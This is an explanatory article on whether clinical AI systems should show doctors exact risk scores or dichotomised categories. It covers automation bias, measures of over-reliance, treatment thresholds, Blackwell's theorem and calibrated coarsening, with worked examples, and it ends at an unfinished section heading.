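# Exact AI values or dichotomised categories for clinicians, and the effect on over-reliance

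## What an AI system can show a clinician, and what counts as over-reliance

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Many newer systems use machine learning to estimate, from past records or images, how strongly a set of findings is associated with a disease. For each new patient, such a system usually computes a score between 0 and 1. Some designers show the clinician this score as a percentage, some convert it to a coloured band, and some show only the word "high" or "low".

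An exact value carries more information than a category, but people can misread it or give it the wrong weight. A category is easy to act on, even if it is wrong. Which display leads to better decisions therefore depends partly on statistics and partly on how clinicians respond to advice.

### One score, five displays

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath, with pain on one side of her chest. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. An AI system computes a score of 0.62 from her record. The hospital could display this score in at least five ways.

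| Display | What the doctor sees | Scores that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "62%" | 0.615 to 0.625 |
| Bar | A bar filled to 62% of its length | About 0.60 to 0.65, judged by eye |
| Four bands | "Band 3 of 4" | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Two levels | "High risk" | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Two levels and an instruction | "High risk, order a scan" | 0.50 to 1.00 |

The percentage, the bar and the four bands are graded displays, which show the doctor roughly how strong the AI's evidence is. "High risk" is a two-level display, which shows her only which side of a cutoff the score fell on. Coarsening means showing fewer distinct messages than the score would allow. Dichotomising, or cutting the score into two categories, is the extreme case.

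"High risk, order a scan" gives the same information about the patient as "High risk" but adds an instruction. A designer could also add that instruction to the number ("62%, order a scan"). If an experiment compared "62%" with "High risk, order a scan" and doctors followed the second message more often, researchers couldn't tell whether the missing number or the added instruction was responsible.

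Certainty is a separate matter, and the word has two meanings. When there are only two possible answers, a score of 0.62 for embolism is also the stated chance that the answer "embolism" is right, and some interfaces label it "confidence: 62%". A message such as "High risk, confidence 62%" therefore shows the clinician a graded value as well as a category. Certainty can also mean how firmly the data support the 0.62 itself. Two models could both display 62%, but the plausible range might be 0.58 to 0.66 for one that has learned from thousands of similar patients and 0.35 to 0.84 for one that has learned from a few dozen.

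Few clinical studies have examined these choices. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Two of them examined whether clinicians saw the system's certainty, and two examined how prescriptive or assertive its wording was.

### How a score becomes a category

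A system labels a score of 0.62 "high risk" because it is above a cut-off, the score at which the display changes from one category to the next. With a cut-off of 0.50, patients at 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, while patients at 0.51 and 0.98 get the same one. The developer usually sets the cut-off in advance, using past patients whose diagnoses are known. Sometimes a hospital changes it, for instance because staff cannot deal with so many alerts. The doctor treating the patient seldom has a say and may not know what the cut-off is.

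A cut-off determines the system's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag. Suppose 1,000 patients come in with chest pain and 200 of them have an embolism. At a cut-off of 0.50, the system flags 140 of the 200, a sensitivity of 70%, and doesn't flag 760 of the other 800, a specificity of 95%. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 0.20, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, so the system finds 40 more emboli but raises 120 more false alarms. Whether the lower cut-off is better depends on how the harm of a missed embolism compares with the harm of a needless scan. That comparison determines the treatment threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

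The word "high" has no fixed meaning. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of invented patients with possible bowel cancer. The researchers classed a cancer risk below 3% as low and one above 6% as high. A doctor who took "high" to mean "probably cancer" would be badly wrong about a patient with a 7% risk.

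A score of 0.62 means a 62% risk only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Pálfi and colleagues explained to half of their GPs that the figure estimates how many people out of 100 with the same risk factors and symptoms are likely to have the cancer. When 100 patients score about 0.62 for embolism, the system is calibrated at that score if 62 of them turn out to have one, but not if 29 do.

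Such a gap can arise without a programming error. Suppose the developers trained the model on records in which half the patients had an embolism, and the hospital uses it where one in five does. A score of 0.62 corresponds to odds of 0.62 to 0.38, or 1.63. The odds of embolism before any findings were 1 to 1 in the training records and are 1 to 4, or 0.25, in the hospital. If the disease looks the same in both places, the corrected odds are 1.63 × 0.25 = 0.41, which is a probability of 29%.

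The uncorrected model would still rank patients correctly, since the correction lowers every score without changing their order. Ranking, or discrimination, is separate from calibration, and developers often advertise only the ranking. A two-level display can work without calibration if somebody sets the cut-off using local patients, but a percentage must be calibrated because the doctor will read it literally.

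### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

The term automation bias comes from psychologists' studies of automated advice in cockpits and control rooms, which preceded their studies in hospitals. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition of it as the tendency to rely on an automated prompt instead of carefully seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice. For example, she orders a scan for a patient with a pulled muscle because the screen shows "high risk", when she would otherwise have thought the scan pointless. In an error of omission, she misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a patient with a clot scores 0.47, which triggers no warning, so nobody examines his swollen leg.

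Lyell and colleagues produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They had 120 medical students in their last two years prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated prescribing system. Every case contained one dangerous prescription. In some cases an alert flagged it, in some there were no alerts, and in others the system missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could consult a drug reference.

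Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. When the alert system failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8%. They withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without alerts and in 64.3% when the system flagged it falsely. The 77.8% figure alone would overstate the software's effect, because students working without it missed the dangerous drug in nearly half of cases. Only the difference of 28.7 percentage points can be attributed to the failed alerts.

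Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting the AI when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against using one to measure the other, because a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

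### Measuring reliance

In most experiments, participants give an answer, see the AI's output, and answer again; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. Eight invented decisions by one doctor show what can be calculated from such data. All figures are probabilities of embolism in per cent, and 50 or more counts as the answer "embolism" for both the doctor and the AI. Patient A is the woman with the score of 0.62. The AI is wrong far more often than a usable system would be, so that the eight decisions include every kind of case.

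| Patient | First estimate | AI score | Final estimate | Embolism? | What happened | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 62 | 55 | Yes | Doctor's error corrected | 0.78 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 45 | Yes | Right advice rejected: under-reliance | 0.17 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 60 | No | Right answer abandoned: over-reliance | 1.00 |
| D | 30 | 80 | 40 | No | Wrong advice resisted | 0.20 |
| E | 70 | 90 | 80 | Yes | Both right from the start | 0.50 |
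| F | 60 | 80 | 70 | No | Both wrong from the start | 0.50 |
| G | 10 | 20 | 10 | No | Both right from the start | 0.00 |
| H | 80 | 30 | 45 | Yes | Right answer abandoned: over-reliance | 0.70 |

The simplest measure of over-reliance is how often a doctor agrees with wrong advice. The AI is wrong about C, D, F and H, and the doctor's final answer matches the AI's in three of the four cases, or 75%. But she had already reached the wrong answer about F by herself. Researchers disagree on what to call such a case. It is over-reliance in the older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe, but it has no label in a newer one, because when advice matches a person's first answer, there is nothing to accept or reject.

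Switching avoids that difficulty by counting only cases where the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's. There are five of these (A, B, C, D and H), and she switches to the AI's answer in three, or 60%. That figure still combines one corrected mistake with two new ones, and separating them requires knowing who was right. In two of the five cases she was wrong and the AI was right, and she took its advice in one. In the other three, she was right and the AI was wrong. She kept her answer in one of these and over-relied on the AI in two.

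In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources, for a total of 736 decisions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). They gave up a correct answer in the other 17, so over-reliance occurred despite the large overall gain in accuracy.

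Weight of advice measures how far an estimate moves, whether or not it crosses the line. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For patient A this is (55 − 30) / (62 − 30) = 0.78. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Across 129 datasets, Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. The GPs whom Pálfi and colleagues studied moved 54% of the way towards the cancer algorithm's advice on average, but few responses were close to that average. They ignored the advice in 29% of responses and adopted it fully in 27%.

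The formula has two weaknesses for comparing displays. It ignores the correct answer, so the doctor's useful shift on A and her harmful shift on H get similar scores. It also requires the advice to be a number, which a doctor who sees only "high risk" doesn't get. An experiment that compares a two-level display with a percentage therefore has to use final answers or the absolute change in estimates.

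Overall agreement, which counts right and wrong advice together, is the least informative measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and that people follow two times in three. They are right every time if they override it only when it is wrong, but just one time in three if they override it only when it is right. So if doctors agree with "high risk" more often than with "62%", the category may have led them to accept more wrong advice, or to accept good advice they had been rejecting.

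Agreement with wrong advice is a much more useful measure when researchers randomly assign clinicians to displays. Each group should then contain about the same number of people who would have erred without the advice, so a difference in agreement between the groups reflects the display. Of the 18 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, only two specifically measured agreement with wrong advice.

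In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging over-reliance case by case. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of every 100 disagreements and the doctor cannot tell which 80. Her best policy is to follow it always, but a case-by-case count would then include 20 instances of over-reliance that she could not have avoided. In their view, a person over-relies only if she sides with the AI, when the two disagree, more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. They count failing to tell good advice from bad as a separate loss. The distinction matters for displays because a score of 0.51 gives the doctor a reason for doubt, which the label "high risk" hides.

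These measures also fit clinical work loosely. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that clinicians often accept part of a recommendation. For example, a doctor who sees "High risk, order a scan" might order a blood test first, which neither follows the advice nor rejects it. The paper also notes that a wrong diagnosis from an AI may still prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient.

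## What is lost when a score is cut in two

The decision to treat a patient is a yes or a no, so someone has to choose a threshold that divides the range of probabilities in two. With a two-level display, the developer sets that threshold in advance for every patient, whereas a graded display lets the doctor set it after considering what else she knows about the patient and what the patient wants. The statistical case for exact values is mostly that the threshold should be chosen at this later stage.

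### The treatment threshold

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out in 1975 where the line should fall. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out their reasoning. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a net benefit, and treating one who doesn't have it does a net harm. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × benefit on average and costs (1 − p) × harm. These are equal when p reaches

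treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If they are equal, it is 50%.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the formula to a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery. They set the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5, because about 5 in 100 women would have a serious complication. About 95 in 100 women die or become severely ill if doctors miss their cancer, compared with 15 in 100 if doctors find it, so the benefit of finding it is 80. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

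A developer who chose the cut-off with the fewest errors would set it at 31% for the same model, treating a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Among 1,000 women like those in the study, 410 of whom have cancer, the 6% cut-off finds about 41 more cancers than the 31% one and wrongly flags about 142 more women. By the paper's weights, the extra cancers found have a benefit of 3,280 and the extra false alarms a harm of 710.

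Even 6% is right only for one decision in one setting. Wynants and colleagues point out that invasive surgery calls for a higher threshold than an MRI scan, and that false alarms do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it. Expert bodies also disagree. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the accepted threshold for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a later US task force raised it.

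Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this. Suppose a blood-thinning drug causes a serious bleed in 3 of every 100 people who take it, and prevents death or severe illness in 15 of every 100 people who have an embolism. A patient who minds both outcomes equally has a threshold of 3/15, or 20%. One who minds a bleed twice as much has a threshold of 6/15, or 40%. If both have a 30% risk of embolism, the first should take the drug and the second should decline it. A cut-off at 20% would label both patients "high", and one at 40% would label both "low". A doctor who saw the 30% figure could compare it with each patient's threshold and treat them differently.

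Often the doctor can also order another test, which makes three options. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one, so a display with one cut-off cannot separate all three options.

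### The statisticians' objections

The best-known criticism of dichotomising is a one-page *BMJ* note by Altman and Royston (2006), *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. It concerns medical research, where investigators often split measurements such as age or bilirubin into "high" and "low" before analysis. They report that splitting at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. It also hides differences within each group and any curve in the relationship between the measurement and the outcome, and it makes nearly identical people on either side of the line look very different. In one model of outcomes in a liver disease, bilirubin kept as a number explained 31% more of the variation than bilirubin split at the median.

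The "third of the data" measures what a researcher loses when looking for an association, not what a doctor loses when she reads "high" on a screen. Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in practice. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer researchers, likewise states that categories are needed for decisions but not for statistical analysis. Altman and Royston's objections about hidden variation and near-identical patients still apply to a display, however, because they concern what the label leaves out.

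Wynants and colleagues point out that if the cut-off is above 30%, a woman with a 30% chance of cancer is labelled "low risk", although a doctor shown the figure might manage her differently. They consider broad categories especially unsuitable when the model is poor at separating the sick from the healthy, or when patients should share in the decision. In their example, an estimated probability of pregnancy can help a couple with fertility problems decide what to do, even if the model predicts pregnancy only moderately well.

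Researchers also tend to choose cut-offs badly. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most striking result, because this exaggerates the difference between the groups. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* examined published cut-offs for heart measurements such as peak oxygen consumption. Differences in the average patient from study to study explained almost all of the conflict between the "optimal" values. The paper concludes that the most statistically significant cut-off is unrelated to the best one for a clinical decision.

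### A thousand patients

A label can change a treatment. In an invented example, an AI system scores 1,000 patients from 0 to 100, and 150 of them turn out to have the disease.

| Score | Patients | Ill | Not ill | Share ill | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 500 | 10 | 490 | 2% | 0.12 |
| 25–49 | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 50–74 | 150 | 45 | 105 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 75–100 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 13.2 |
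| "Low" (0–49) | 750 | 35 | 715 | 5% | 0.28 |
| "High" (50–100) | 250 | 115 | 135 | 46% | 4.8 |

The scores rank patients well but are not calibrated, since only 30% of those scoring 50 to 74 are ill. A doctor can still use them if she knows the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The label "high" applies to 115 of the 150 ill patients (77%) and 135 of the 850 others (16%), a ratio of 4.8. Scores of 50 to 74 occur in 30% of the ill and 12% of the others, a ratio of 2.4. The label combines this fairly weak evidence with the much stronger evidence of a score above 75.

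To combine a likelihood ratio with her own estimate, the doctor converts the estimate to odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Suppose she has examined a patient and puts the chance of disease at 40%, using findings that don't tend to go with high or low scores, either among ill patients or among healthy ones. Her odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the screen shows "high", the odds become 0.67 × 4.8 = 3.2, a probability of 76%. If it shows "50–74", they become 0.67 × 2.4 = 1.6, or 62%. With a treatment threshold of 70%, she treats the patient if the screen shows "high" but not if it shows "50–74", although the AI computed the same score.

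Among 1,000 patients whose chance of illness she correctly puts at 40%, 400 are ill, and about 194 of the 1,000 score between 50 and 74. Shown "high", she treats all 194, of whom 120 are ill and 74 are not. A threshold of 70% means that treating a healthy patient does 7 units of harm if treating an ill one does 3 units of good. Treating the group therefore does 120 × 3 = 360 units of good and 74 × 7 = 518 units of harm.

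The label can also lead to too little treatment. The next table gives the doctor's final probability for three starting estimates.

| Her own estimate | "Low" | "High" | 0–24 | 25–49 | 50–74 | 75–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 55% | 3% | 14% | 38% | 77% |
| 40% | 16% | 76% | 7% | 30% | 62% | 90% |
| 60% | 29% | 88% | 15% | 49% | 78% | 95% |

A doctor who starts with a 20% estimate of disease reaches only 55% when the display shows "high", so with a treatment threshold of 70% she never treats. With the four bands, she would have seen that patients scoring above 75 have a 77% chance of disease. A doctor who starts at 60% makes the same decisions with either display, treating everyone who scores above 50 and nobody who scores below it.

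The two labels and the bands lead to more differences in care when she can order a test. Suppose she should do nothing below 10%, test between 10% and 70%, and treat above 70%. Starting from 40%, she tests every patient labelled "low" and treats every patient labelled "high". With the bands, she would send home those scoring under 25, test those between 25 and 74, and treat only those at 75 or above. With only the two labels, she therefore needlessly tests patients scoring under 25 and treats those between 50 and 74 without testing them.

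### Blackwell's principle

These results are instances of a general theorem. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one source of information more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with it any result she could achieve with the other, whatever decision she faces. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the poorer signal from the richer one by a fixed procedure, without knowing the truth.

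A two-level display meets that condition. A doctor who sees 62 can apply the cut-off herself, get "high", and do whatever she would have done with the label, or she may find something better to do. She could not work back to 62 from "high" alone. A doctor who updates correctly therefore never does worse, on average, with the exact value than with the label.

*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the result for both random and fixed procedures. Economists call the poorer signal a garbling of the richer one, and under garbling the expected value of any decision stays the same or falls. For a disease that is either present or absent, Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. In the table of 1,000 patients, a doctor who treats everyone labelled "high" treats 77% of the ill and 16%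 of the healthy. With four bands she can still do that, but she can also choose to treat 47% of the ill and 4% of the healthy, or 93% of the ill and 42% of the healthy, depending on which error she minds more.

The doctor's own findings cannot be relied on to make up for what the label leaves out. Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that if one source is better than another, it stays at least as good when each is combined with the same independent evidence. For a label computed from a score, this holds even if the doctor's findings overlap with the AI's, provided she knows how they overlap, because she can still apply the cut-off to the score and keep her findings as they were.

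The guarantee holds on average, not for every patient. Of the 194 patients scoring 50 to 74, the 120 who are ill would have been better off with the misleading label, because they would have been treated. The finer display is still better overall because it prevents more harm to the other 74 than it causes to these 120.

It also ranks only pairs of signals where one could be derived from the other, so it usually cannot rank two cut-offs on the same score. For the doctor who starts at 40% and treats above 70%, a cut-off at 75 would be better than one at 50, and as good as the four bands. If her treatment threshold were 50%, the cut-off at 50 would be better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which uses Blackwell's criterion to compare people's judgements of blood-cell images, makes the similar point that two sets of probabilities can separate ill from healthy equally well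 by a standard summary measure and still favour opposite decisions at different treatment thresholds.

Blackwell's theorem assumes a reader who "updates correctly". In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) explain that an informative signal cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, because she can always ignore it. They also show that this guarantee fails for a person who misjudges how the AI's evidence relates to her own. The theorem therefore establishes what benefit the score makes possible, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it real clinicians get.

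### When a cut-off costs nothing

Dichotomising loses nothing if every score that shares a label would have led to the same action, as with the doctor who starts at 60% in the table. More generally, a single cut-off is enough when there are only two possible actions, the cut-off equals the patient's treatment threshold, and the person deciding has no further evidence that could change the decision.

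Those conditions describe an automatic rule better than a consultation. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) notes that when a decision uses only a calibrated confidence value, the best possible policy is to act above a fixed threshold. This changes once the person has information of her own. Even if 60% of all patients with a stated risk of 60% are ill, the share could be 80% among those who look unwell to the doctor and 30% among those who don't. The paper proves that in some such cases, a rule that always treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act falls short of the best policy, even if it is more flexible than a fixed threshold. A doctor given a calibrated percentage therefore still needs to know how the AI's evidence fits with her own.

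A hospital can come close to the conditions in a narrow task. An alarm might tell a nurse to repeat a blood pressure reading, which is easy, nearly harmless and worth doing for almost anyone above the cut-off. Blackwell's theorem also assumes that reading and combining evidence takes no time or effort, but even seconds matter in a resuscitation room. Despite their objections, Wynants and colleagues accept that emergency medicine and triage leave little room for deliberation, and that risk groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier there.

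A developer can also bring categories closer to exact values by using several cut-offs. Altman and Royston say that four or five groups can lose fairly little information, and REMARK says that the loss is greatest with two. In the table of 1,000 patients, four bands were enough for the doctor who starts at 40% to distinguish when to do nothing, test or treat.

### How much detail is worth showing

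A more precise score helps only if it separates patients whose risks differ. If people who score 61 are ill as often as people who score 63, merging the two scores loses no information. In that case, the extra digits in "62.37%" also add nothing, and an ideal reasoner would ignore them. Extra digits are useful only when the model has enough data to estimate risk that precisely and the difference could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

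*Diagnostic performance of AI-powered prostate MRI against biopsy ground truth* (Bayerl, Appel and colleagues, 2026) compared two outputs of the same commercial AI system, a fine-grained score and a coarser category, on 122 past examinations, all followed by a biopsy. Biopsies found clinically significant cancer in 57. The software gives each suspicious area a score between 60 and 100, and also a category on PI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion on prostate MRI. Scores of 60 to 79 become category 3. Scores of 80 and above become category 4, or category 5 if the area measures at least 15 mm across.

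Bayerl and colleagues compared the two outputs by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. (For the 1,000 invented patients, the four bands have an AUC of 0.87 and the two labels 0.80.) For significant cancer, the near-continuous score had an AUC of 0.882 and the PI-RADS categories 0.833. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.108. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable advantage for the score or with none. The researchers say that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of equivalence.

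The score did look better than the categories at one cut-off. Counting categories 4 and 5 as positive caught 94.7% of significant cancers and correctly cleared 63.1% of the other examinations. A cut-off of 81 on the score caught the same cancers and cleared 70.8%. The gain came entirely from five examinations with a score of exactly 80, none of which had significant cancer. A difference of only five examinations could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance, and the researchers had picked 81 because it worked best on this same set of examinations.

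This is weak evidence against exact values, and it is barely relevant to two-level displays. The coarse output had four levels, counting the 31 examinations in which the software found nothing, and Altman and Royston would expect little loss from four. The categories also aren't based on the score alone, because the size of the area decides between categories 4 and 5, so Blackwell's principle doesn't guarantee that the score will do at least as well. The score also isn't a probability. The study tested the software alone, without radiologists reading either output.

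Another argument for categories is that they may be easier to validate than a continuous score. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, write that validating a continuous risk score may take a larger sample than usual, because the developer has to check calibration, ranking and whether the score improves decisions. As a practical alternative, they suggest dividing the score into a few risk strata, then measuring the proportion of patients who are ill and the likelihood ratio in each stratum on new patients. They argue that such strata can often make a model's clinical usefulness clearer than a score does.

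Of the 1,000 patients, for example, 150 score from 50 to 74, and 45 of those are ill. The plausible range around that 30% is about 23% to 38%. If the 150 patients are spread evenly across the band, only six score exactly 62, and if two of those six are ill, the plausible range is 4% to 78%. To narrow this range, developers fit a smooth curve through all the scores, so that patients at 60 and 64 help to estimate the risk at 62, but then the stated risk depends on the curve having the right shape. A doctor who sees "50–74: 30% of such patients were ill" has a figure that someone has checked directly.

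This favours a few validated bands over an unvalidated percentage, but gives no particular support to using two labels. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting a score's sensitivity and specificity at many cut-offs, since clinicians may choose different ones. Wynants and colleagues ask developers to present results for several cut-offs instead of building one into the model.

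## Why fewer categories can help someone who misweighs numbers

Blackwell's theorem does not apply to a doctor who gives the AI too much or too little weight. She might see "62%", discount it, and send home a patient she would have treated if the screen had shown "high".

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, work out when hiding detail can correct such mistakes and where the cut-off should then go. Their example is a loan specialist deciding whether to approve an application, but the theory covers any yes-or-no decision a person makes with an AI's advice.

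### The model

The model has a designer and a decision-maker, here a doctor. The designer chooses a rule for turning scores into messages and tells the doctor the rule. The AI then scores a patient, and the doctor sees the resulting message. She also has her own evidence, which economists call a private signal, such as what she found when she examined the patient. She combines the message with this evidence to estimate the probability of disease, and treats the patient if it is above the treatment threshold.

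The designer and the doctor want the same outcome and agree on the harm of treating a healthy patient and the benefit of treating an ill one, but they may disagree about probabilities. The designer judges each decision by the probability that Bayes' rule gives, found by multiplying the doctor's odds by the correct likelihood ratio. The doctor may arrive at a different probability. The model doesn't specify why, and requires only that her estimate changes smoothly and that a higher message never lowers it. The designer may merge neighbouring scores but may not reorder them, so a score of 20 can never be "high" while a score of 60 is "low".

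A single number, a, can describe one common kind of bias:

final odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio)^a

A doctor with a = 1 updates correctly, one with a above 1 overweights the AI, and one with a below 1 underweights it. For example, a doctor with a = 2 treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as 16, and a doctor with a = 0.5 treats it as 2. Dreyfuss and Hoong call overweighting "automation bias" and underweighting "automation neglect". Psychologists use "automation bias" more broadly.

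### Too little weight and too much

The table of 1,000 patients shows how a label can help. Suppose the treatment threshold is 50%, which means both kinds of error are equally bad.

A doctor with a = 0.6 examines a patient and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The score falls in the 50–74 band, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. The correct probability is now 51%, just high enough to treat, but she underweights the score, reaches only 42% and doesn't treat. If the screen shows "high" instead, the likelihood ratio is 4.8. She underweights this too, but reaches 52% and treats. The label overstates the evidence for this patient by about enough to cancel her bias.

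A doctor with a = 2 makes the opposite mistake. She starts at 20% and sees the same band, but she reaches 60% instead of the correct 38%, so she treats. A cut-off at 50 makes her error worse, because "high" takes her to 85%. Even an unbiased doctor would reach 55% with that label and treat. With a cut-off at 75, the patient is "low" and the doctor's estimate falls to 7%. This is far below the correct figure, but she rightly decides not to treat.

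These calculations simplify the paper's rule by applying *a* to the likelihood ratio of the whole category. In the paper, a doctor who sees "high" holds an average of the beliefs she would have held at each score in the category. Under that rule, the first doctor would reach 54% instead of 52% and would still treat.

Correcting the second doctor helps more than correcting the first. Among 1,000 patients whom the first doctor puts at 30%, about 176 score between 50 and 74. Treating them helps 90 who are ill and harms 86 who are not, a net gain of 4. Among 1,000 patients whom the second doctor puts at 20%, about 159 fall in that band, 60 of them ill and 99 not. Stopping her from treating them gives a net gain of 39.

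### Why some cut-off helps when the designer knows the doctor's findings

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the designer should show the full score to a doctor who updates correctly, which agrees with Blackwell.

The second result concerns a biased doctor whose private signal the designer knows. The best message then has just two levels, and it does strictly better than the full score. The proof starts from the score at which this doctor, reading exact values, would switch from not treating to treating. Suppose she switches at 60 when she ought to switch at 70. If the designer puts the cut-off at 60, she treats patients labelled "high" and not those labelled "low", just as she would have done with exact scores. If the designer then raises the cut-off to 61, the "low" category gains a few scores that would have led her to treat, but too few to change her decision about the category as a whole.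 She stops treating those patients, which is correct. The designer can continue until the cut-off reaches 70 or she stops following the message.

If a doctor overweights the AI and wouldn't treat without it, the designer can always put the cut-off at the correct score, and she will make every decision correctly. The same cut-off works for a doctor who underweights the AI if her bias is mild. If it is severe, "high" won't persuade her to treat unless the designer reserves it for stronger evidence by setting the cut-off higher.

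A cut-off that ignores this limit can do a lot of harm. Suppose the doctor who starts at 30% has a = 0.4 instead of 0.6. With a cut-off at 50, "high" raises her estimate only to 45%, so she treats nobody. With the four bands, she would have treated patients scoring 75 or above, because her estimate for them reaches 55%. Among 1,000 of her patients, the label leaves untreated 140 ill people and 25 healthy people whom she would have treated with the bands. That net loss of 115 is far larger than the net gain of 4 from the same label when a = 0.6.

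### One cut-off for many patients

In practice, the designer sets the cut-off before the doctor has examined anyone, so the same cut-off has to serve for patients she thinks are probably well and patients she thinks are probably ill. The next table shows the number of ill patients she treats minus the number of healthy patients she treats, for 1,000 patients at each starting estimate.

| Weight on the AI | Own estimate | Best possible | Four bands | Cut-off at 50 | Cut-off at 75 |
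|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 | 20% | 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| a = 0.6 | 30% | 119 | 115 | 119 | 115 |
| a = 0.6 | 40% | 211 | 211 | 211 | 165 |
| a = 2 | 20% | 65 | 26 | 26 | 65 |
| a = 2 | 30% | 119 | 119 | 119 | 115 |
| a = 2 | 40% | 211 | 211 | 211 | 165 |

For the doctor who underweights the AI, replacing the four bands with a single cut-off at 50 gains 4 when her starting estimate is 30% but loses 65 when it is 20%, because "high" no longer persuades her there. For the doctor who overweights the AI, a cut-off at 75 gains 39 at 20% and loses 46 at 40%. Whether either cut-off beats the four bands overall depends on how many patients the doctor sees at each starting estimate.

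Under the third proposition, the best place for a single cut-off in this situation is roughly the score at which someone who knew only the AI's output would start to treat. In the example that is 75, because 70% of patients scoring above it are ill, compared with 30% of those scoring 50 to 74. The proposition doesn't establish that this cut-off beats the full score, which Dreyfuss and Hoong leave as a question for experiments. In the table, a cut-off at 75 never does better than the four bands for the doctor with a = 0.6.

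The approximation in the proposition also requires that a small shift in the cut-off barely changes who follows it, and that the cases in which people follow it resemble the rest. Moving a cut-off changes which scores count as "high" and also the patients for whom the label can change the doctor's decision. The doctor with a = 0.6 follows a cut-off at 50 when her own estimate is between 28% and 68%, and one at 75 when her estimate is between 18% and 59%. Outside the range for a given cut-off, she makes the same decision whatever the label.

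Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that both conditions are often met, since few people would react differently to cut-offs of 50% and 52%, and those who ignore the message probably come from both extremes. The second condition looks doubtful when a disease is uncommon. Only 15% of the 1,000 patients are ill, so if this doctor learns nothing from her examination, she starts at 15%, which is too low for her to follow even a cut-off at 75. She follows it mainly for patients who already looked unwell to her.

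### What the designer has to know

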